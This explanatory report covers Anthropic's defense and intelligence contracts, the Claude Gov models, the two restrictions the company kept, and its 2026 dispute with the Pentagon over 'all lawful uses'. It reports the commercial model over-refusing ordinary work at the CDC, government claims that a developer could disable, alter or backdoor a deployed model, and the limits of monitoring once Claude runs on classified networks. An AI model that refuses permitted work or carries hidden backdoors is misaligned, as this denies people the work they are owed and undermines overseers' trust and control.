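# Anthropic's leaders and US national security agencies: contracts, limits on use and the Pentagon dispute

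## How Anthropic came to work for defense and intelligence agencies, 2024 to August 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a large language model. This is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, analyze documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Dario Amodei, a co-founder, is the chief executive.

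American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's largest such relationship was with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). It broke down in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give up its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Much of each side's later argument depends on how the relationship had worked until then, and on what Anthropic could still do once its software was inside a classified network.

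### Why a safety company sought military work

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes the company's guiding principle as making the most capable AI systems also the safest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and supplying a military is not an obvious way to pursue that purpose.

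In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) justified working with these agencies by citing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies against autocratic rivals. His implied reasoning is that AI will add to military and intelligence strength, that autocracies will use it whatever American companies decide, and that democracies can hardly stay ahead if the companies with the best models refuse to work for them. As proof of sincerity, he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and had pressed for export controls on chips.

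The argument for giving democracies a lead in AI also implies a limit on how they use it, since on this view the lead is worth having only while they remain democracies. In a January 2026 essay, parts of which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

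Both texts date from 2026, when Amodei was already arguing with the Pentagon, so they are better evidence of the case he makes than of the company's motives in 2024. Anthropic also had an ordinary commercial motive. A November 2024 news report, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, described AI vendors courting defense customers for "strategic and fiscal reasons" and said Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $40 billion. Amodei's argument also shows only that democracies should have good AI, not that Anthropic needed to supply it, since other American companies were willing to sell it to them. The argument is stronger if Claude was better than the alternatives, and by Anthropic's account the Pentagon said it was for some of the projects they discussed in 2025.

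### Onto classified networks

Anthropic says it began laying the groundwork for government customers in 2023. This work came to include joining a government consortium on AI safety research, forming partnerships with cloud providers and obtaining the security approvals that federal customers require. Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* reports that Anthropic had collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, but the chronology that the California district court treated as undisputed begins in 2024. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret setting.

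The public turning point came on November 7, 2024, when Palantir, a data analytics company that had long worked for the government, announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, which agencies use to apply models to their own data, and the accredited environment where everything ran. AWS supplied the cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, its service for running machine learning models. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that Amazon was also a key investor in Anthropic.

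The environment was rated Impact Level 6 on the Pentagon's scale for what a cloud service may hold. Under the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret, one step below Top Secret. The partners listed fairly bureaucratic uses: processing large volumes of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide under time pressure "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

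Anthropic had by then written exceptions into its usage policy, which says what customers may not do with Claude. The 2024 exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and for warning of possible military activity. They did not cover designing or deploying weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation or malicious cyber operations. The terms later loosened, and by January 2026, the district court found, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The Pentagon's terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

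### Claude Gov and how it reaches a user

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. It again used them through partners' platforms. The public learned of Claude Gov in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported the news on June 5, a day before the date on Anthropic's own page. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy had taken on Anthropic's public sector business early that year. Ramasamy described the models as custom-built from customers' feedback.

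The most important difference between the Claude Gov and commercial models is how often they refuse requests. Claude is trained to decline some requests, and much routine intelligence work resembles what an ordinary user should not be doing. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that the new models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". They also handle intelligence and defense documents, relevant languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data better. Refusals were also a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial model refused some prompts in 2025 and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for public health work.

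The district court's order gives the fullest public description of how a Claude Gov model reaches its users. Anthropic trains the model and delivers the finished version to either the Pentagon or a main defense contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluation, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise this testing, though it responds to feedback and requests. The model goes into operational use only after it is approved.

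From then on, the model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The company cannot patch it like ordinary software, so to change anything it must train a replacement, which goes through the tests again. These facts come largely from Anthropic's sworn evidence, but the government offered nothing to rebut them, and the judge accepted them.

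Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, and they survive unevenly in the government version.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training that shapes the model's behavior | Yes | Yes, with fewer refusals |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
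| Usage policy | Full commercial terms | Fewer restrictions; a purely contractual limit |

The only safeguards against forbidden uses by Pentagon users are therefore a signed agreement and any tendency to refuse that the model has from its training. Anthropic cannot technically enforce the policy or directly see whether anyone is breaking it.

### Clearances and cloud approvals

Anthropic also had to pass vetting as a company. After an 18-month review, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that vets contractors, granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects. The usage restrictions were in force at the time, which the district court took as a sign that nobody at the Pentagon then regarded them as a security risk.

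Cloud approvals are separate because each applies to a service running in a particular cloud. One set was under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which is the government's common system for authorizing cloud products. Its High level is for data whose loss or exposure could do severe or catastrophic harm, typically in law enforcement, emergency services, finance and health. The other set used the Pentagon's own scale. Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and Level 5 adds national security systems.

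AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), dated May 23, announced all three approvals for Claude on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. Anthropic publicized them on June 11, and the court also dates them to June. They applied to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models only as possible additions, so the approved models were older than Anthropic's newest. Claude was already working with Secret material through Palantir half a year before it had these approvals for sensitive unclassified work on AWS.

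### The July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon

Until the summer of 2025, the Pentagon got access to Claude through other companies. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's award was its first direct agreement with that office. It was a prototype "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the Pentagon uses to get new technology built quickly.

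The $200 million often cited in press coverage as the size of this contract is its ceiling, and far less had been committed by mid-August 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a value of $200,000,000 but only $1,999,998, or one percent, as obligated (legally committed) at the time of award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (2025), a contract-tracking record last modified on August 15, 2025, still shows total obligations of $2.0 million. These are amounts committed, which may differ from amounts paid. The Pentagon's notice estimates completion in July 2026, while HigherGov lists an end date of July 14, 2027, which fits the two-year term that Anthropic and the court both give.

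The July award alone is a poor explanation for Anthropic's interest in defense, because two million dollars is trivial compared with the revenue Amodei says the company gave up over China. The prospect of much larger contracts afterward is a better explanation.

What the companies agreed to do became public more than a year later. Reporters working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these documents. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from warfighting to logistics and intelligence.

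Much of the rest concerns advice. An information-sharing clause in all four agreements allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was going. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They would also provide "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers future AI models might bring, so the Pentagon could avoid surprises. The stated hope was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

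Anthropic's July 2025 announcement was accurate but did not mention autonomous systems. In it, the company described prototypes tuned on Pentagon data, work with defense experts to anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchanges of technical insights. The early work seems to have been modest, since by the company's account it spent the period scoping out ways the Pentagon might use Claude. Later amendments added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

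### Civilian agencies, nuclear laboratories and an advisory council

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that agencies in all three branches of government could use Claude for up to a year at $1 per agency (GSA 2025), which extended the relationship well beyond defense. The district court describes this as an agreement to deliver Claude Gov, but that looks like a slip, because the announcement lists two other products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, the second for sensitive unclassified work. Commenting on the deal, Amodei repeated his usual theme that government use of AI would help maintain America's "competitive advantage".

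In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, decided to offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic said this would help with nuclear deterrence, among other fields. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, also funded projects that used Anthropic's models. This is clear because in March 2026 the agency told its teams to pause such work and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

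On August 27, 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of 11 people, listed with their careers in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Two were former senators, Republican Roy Blunt and Democrat Jon Tester, who had chaired the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. Patrick Shanahan had been acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration. David Cohen had been deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber had run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and Christopher Fonzone had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty had led the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump, and Jill Hruby had led it under Biden. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken had advised House and Senate leaders from opposite parties on national security.

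The eleventh member, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board of directors, as Anthropic explained when he was appointed. The council only advises. Its stated tasks were to find valuable uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and science, to deepen the company's ties with government, and to help develop industry standards for responsible national security work. Anthropic planned to enlarge the council as those ties grew, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*.

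### Objections to doing the work at all

Some of Anthropic's natural allies objected at once to the Palantir deal. A post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, ends with two complaints. The first is that Anthropic has "no way of guaranteeing" how an agency uses Claude, especially on Amazon hardware that Anthropic does not control and cannot inspect. The second is that, judging by the deal, Anthropic takes safety to mean stopping AI from doing unintended harm and does not object to harm that a customer intends.

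The complaint about enforcement has held up very well. It is close to what the district court found in August 2026, and Anthropic relied on the same point in its defense, because a company that cannot access a deployed model can hardly sabotage it. The complaint about safety is harder to settle. Anthropic did prohibit some intended harms, and it later refused to drop two of those prohibitions. For the other harms, Amodei's position implies that force used lawfully by a democracy helps protect people. How convincing that is depends mostly on how far one trusts the American government to obey the law, and on whether the law is good enough.

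Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the contract papers showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She said companies like Anthropic were proclaiming firm red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The charge of inconsistency seems overstated in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon's terms already included the ban on lethal autonomous warfare when the company signed, and "autonomous systems" covers far more than weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei has also openly called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. But the documents provide good support for Goodfriend's broader point that these companies were much closer to the Pentagon's AI program than the public knew.

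Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the risk forecasting. She argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as "a purported AI arms race". She preferred independent assessment. Her objection challenges Amodei's case for selling to the military, because the race with autocracies is the main reason he gives, and under the July agreement his company was also paid to advise the military on future risks.

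Anthropic did not comment to The Intercept. The closest it came to a reply was in its lawsuit, where it called its founding beliefs "fully compatible" with responsible use of Claude by the Pentagon, and in Amodei's statement of February 2026. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company claimed a say over a short list of uses, fixed in advance by contract, and left everything else to the customer.

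## The limits Anthropic defended and the talks that failed, to 26 February 2026

The list of forbidden uses was much longer in 2024. Anthropic gave up most of the items in stages, and the talks failed over the two that remained.

### How the usage policy loosened

Anthropic's public usage policy lets the company write separate terms for government customers. The clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows Anthropic to tailor restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

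Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence work in June 2024, in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. The company suggested there that early warning of military activity could open "a window for diplomacy". The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

*Anthropic plans national security expansion* (Axios, 2025) reported that by October 2025 the company was planning to greatly expand Claude's national security uses. Claude had previously only analyzed cyber threats. Under the plan, the Pentagon could also use it to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. Claude could also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, write war games and training materials, and run in test environments where agencies could explore future uses. Axios' source attributed the change to AI models becoming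 more capable and reliable.

The looser terms in force by January 2026, which allowed offensive cyber operations, seem to have resulted from this plan. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not mention a human in the loop in its summary of these terms, so it is unclear whether they still required one.

Anthropic's final offer kept only the two restrictions, which the court described as prohibiting "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In his February statement, Amodei called the prohibited uses "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The two versions of the surveillance ban differ slightly in whom they protect. A ban on surveillance of Americans protects an American living in Paris but not a foreign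 student in Ohio, while a ban on domestic surveillance may protect the student but not the American in Paris.

Amodei told CBS News that under this offer Anthropic accepted about 98 to 99 percent of uses, PPC Land reported. The military could also use Claude in partially autonomous weapons. By Amodei's definition, this meant Claude could help find and rank targets as long as a person decided whether to strike.

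Anthropic's limits also allowed spying on foreigners, even on a large scale. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual court order, as Goitein (2026) explained to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*. The government also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners. Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, according to a New York Times account that The Spokesman-Review summarized. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, objected that this material surely includes the Section 702 database and therefore many Americans' communications. The objection seems right. Anthropic's restriction protected Americans from some kinds of mass analysis but did not restrict this large existing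 program.

### Amodei's reasons for the two restrictions

Amodei's case against mass surveillance is mostly about the law. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece together millions of them. Amodei argued that AI can turn these records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for everyone. To the extent that this is legal, he wrote, it is only because the law has not caught up. He also told the Pentagon by email that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

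On this argument, better models make the problem worse, and the restriction would have to last until Congress or the courts changed the law. Anthropic also raised one technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that would not answer the main objection.

Amodei based his case against fully autonomous weapons on the limits of the technology, and he presented the restriction as temporary. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that current models were "simply not reliable enough" and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also said that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the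 systems more reliable, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

The Pentagon tests every Claude model before using it, so Anthropic needs to explain why its own view of the models' reliability should prevail. Amodei wrote in an email of January 15, 2026, that the proposed limits came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. This is plausible, because a developer sees its models fail in far more settings than any one customer does. But his public statement cites no test results, so readers have to take Anthropic's judgment largely on trust.

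Amodei also had a political reason for the limits. His January essay called for limits on AI abuses within democracies and discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government with both would need the cooperation of far fewer people to control its population. That worry would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly, so it fits poorly with the claim that reliability is the only obstacle.

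### Why the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, or until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). He also wrote, in almost the reverse of Amodei's position on weapons, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's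 behavior matches what people intend.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, led the talks. He argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to a person who described the discussions to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected leaders answer to voters and courts for how they use force. Most suppliers of weapons and software have no say over how the military uses their products.

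Officials also made a practical argument against the restrictions. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that both restrictions had gray areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," another official told Albergotti (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, 2026).

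The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would not seem to prevent anything the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon would reply that it objected to a company having the right to forbid uses at all, whichever uses it chose. But Michael also had future weapons in mind. The New American, a conservative magazine, quoted him as saying that he needed a partner for autonomous systems "because someday it'll be real", one who was "not going to wig out in the middle". Parnell's statement therefore described what the Pentagon wanted at the time, and was much weaker than a contractual promise about what it would do later.

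### What Pentagon policy says about autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own rules for these weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is close to Amodei's definition.

The directive allows such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who decides when and where to switch a system on may satisfy this rule, even if nobody approves each target. Developers must also test the weapon rigorously under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous designs before development and again before use in the field.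 Michael's office is one of those that must approve development. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore let the Pentagon put Claude in a fully autonomous weapon that had passed this process, provided the weapon also complied with the law of war. A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without Congress, because it is policy rather than statute. In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to align existing AI guidance with his strategy and had Michael's office set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board's power, as written, is broad enough to cover it.

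### One request under both sets of terms

Suppose a Pentagon analyst has location data on two million Americans, none of them suspected of anything. The data was recorded by phone apps and bought from a commercial broker, and it identifies each phone only by a code. The analyst asks Claude to work out where each phone is kept overnight, match those places to address records, note which phones are regularly in the same place at the same time, and write a profile of every owner.

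Under the "all lawful uses" clause, this is allowed if it is legal, which is contested. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. It called the decision narrow and did not consider data that the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. Fortune (2026) noted that the government has often considered such bulk purchases legal. Scott, who runs the surveillance program at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls them a loophole that undermines constitutional rights. The House passed a bill to close it in 2024, but the Senate did not act.

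Pentagon intelligence rules treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available, but they add some protection by requiring that collecting information about Americans serve an authorized mission. If the Pentagon's lawyers decided that the analyst's project met this requirement, the contract would impose no further limit.

Anthropic's terms rule out the request even if every lawyer approves it. The request is close to the example Amodei gave in his statement. The table shows other requests that are harder to classify.

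| Request | "All lawful uses" | With the two restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one American suspect under a court order | Yes | Probably yes, since this is not mass surveillance |
| Analyze foreigners' messages collected under Section 702 | Yes | Yes, although some Americans' messages are among them |
| Profile two million Americans from purchased data | Yes, if lawful, which is contested | No |
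| Count phones near a port without identifying anyone | Yes, if lawful | Unclear |

The last row supports the Pentagon's complaint about gray areas. Amodei did not say how many people must be surveilled before it counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether purely statistical work counts. But the Pentagon's preferred word, "lawful", also has a gray area. Just Security, a national security law journal, has urged Congress to ask when the government believes it may surveil Americans with AI and on what authority. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" accepts the government's answers without necessarily knowing them.

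The negotiators faced a real version of this example. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon wanted Claude for the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and browsing data, and that Anthropic balked. In an internal memo that Coinlive summarized, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon asked near the end of the talks to delete a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Parnell's statement unless the Pentagon did not regard such analysis as mass surveillance. The Pentagon had a serious reason to want the data. The Spokesman-Review noted that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored open sources about adversaries. That is a good argument for buying data about adversaries, but a much weaker one for profiling Americans in bulk.

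### The talks from September 2025

Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, reviewed its contracts and concluded that Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. In September, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon demanded for the first time that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says the Pentagon had not previously objected to the two restrictions. Some months later, Hegseth's memorandum made the demand a rule for every AI supplier.

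An exchange about missile defense in early December did lasting damage. Michael asked how Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would apply if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense. Michael later swore in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the restrictions.

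Nobody has published a recording or transcript, and both sides had reasons to remember the conversation their own way. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic could have offered a standing exception for missile defense and, separately, a phone call for cases nobody had foreseen. To Anthropic, such a call would be a concession, since it could only loosen the rules. Michael heard a supplier asking to be consulted in the middle of a war, which no military would accept. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in any case, so unless Claude itself refused, the military would have risked only a breach of contract by ignoring the rule.

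Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from then until March. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several of the emails. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Amodei's "revised POV", and Amodei restated his limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and denied that the Pentagon distinguished between defensive and offensive weapons, which rejected the kind of exception Anthropic was offering for missile defense. Amodei answered that American law does permit some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The Next Web also notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

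The suspicion grew after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January. The military used Claude through Palantir, a contractor. A senior official told Axios that after the operation an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part. The official said the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Albergotti reported that the question alarmed a Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

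Someone at Anthropic probably did ask a question, since the company's denial leaves room for a technical one, but its meaning is unclear. The court papers describe a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The district court observed that they do not show whether the comment concerned Claude's performance, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

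On February 15 Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off, although the official it quoted admitted that Claude would be hard to replace because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government work. That night Amodei emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have been "lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

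### The February 24 meeting and the refusal

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Amodei repeated that Claude could automate missile defense.

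Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defense needs.

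Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its model as essential to it. The threats made some sense as a bargaining position, since the Pentagon wanted Claude on its own terms or not at all, but they conflict as claims about the same software. A government that believed a supplier might sabotage its product would not force the supplier to keep providing it. Albergotti thought the government was more likely to use the Defense Production Act, but noted that Anthropic might challenge the Act's use on software. The government chose the designation instead, so that question was never tested.

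The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Michael said it contained concessions and that he was open to more talks, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported. Anthropic said the text made virtually no progress on either restriction, according to Finviz.

On February 26, a day before the deadline, Amodei published his refusal: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and asked it to reconsider. If it would not, he wrote, Anthropic would help it switch suppliers and meanwhile keep Claude available "for as long as required" on the terms already offered.

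## The supply chain risk designation and the two court cases

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime.

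A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he made two formal determinations against Anthropic, one under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, and one under Section 4713, a supply chain security law. Anthropic received notice of both the next day.

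These acts differed greatly in reach. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, gave an example of each in her March ruling, which *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces. Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's post would bar a company from defense work if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

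The formal determinations covered only procurement, and government lawyers read the Section 3252 designation narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said contractors could use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by other means. That concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a sabotaged model could insert flaws in that software.

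### What the two laws allow

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left Pentagon systems open to attack. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too. The two sections define supply chain risk in similar ways, but the differences became very important in court.

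| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency may block | The supplier's role in contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
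| Findings required in writing | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other main steps | Consult procurement officials; tell Congress which milder measures were considered and why they would not do | Notify the supplier and let it respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

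For designations under Section 3252, Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Neither law lets a defense secretary order contractors to stop all business with a company, and the government eventually conceded that this part of Hegseth's post had no statutory basis.

### Michael's memorandum and his email

The Pentagon's reasons for the Section 3252 designation are in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael had also been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, and he gave four reasons:

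- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does, which he called an "operational veto".
- It had claimed an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation.

Michael also described technical dangers. He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and a "black box controlled by a hostile party" might hide biases or backdoors.

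On the morning of March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." He added that he hoped the new language would work because he was running out of time.

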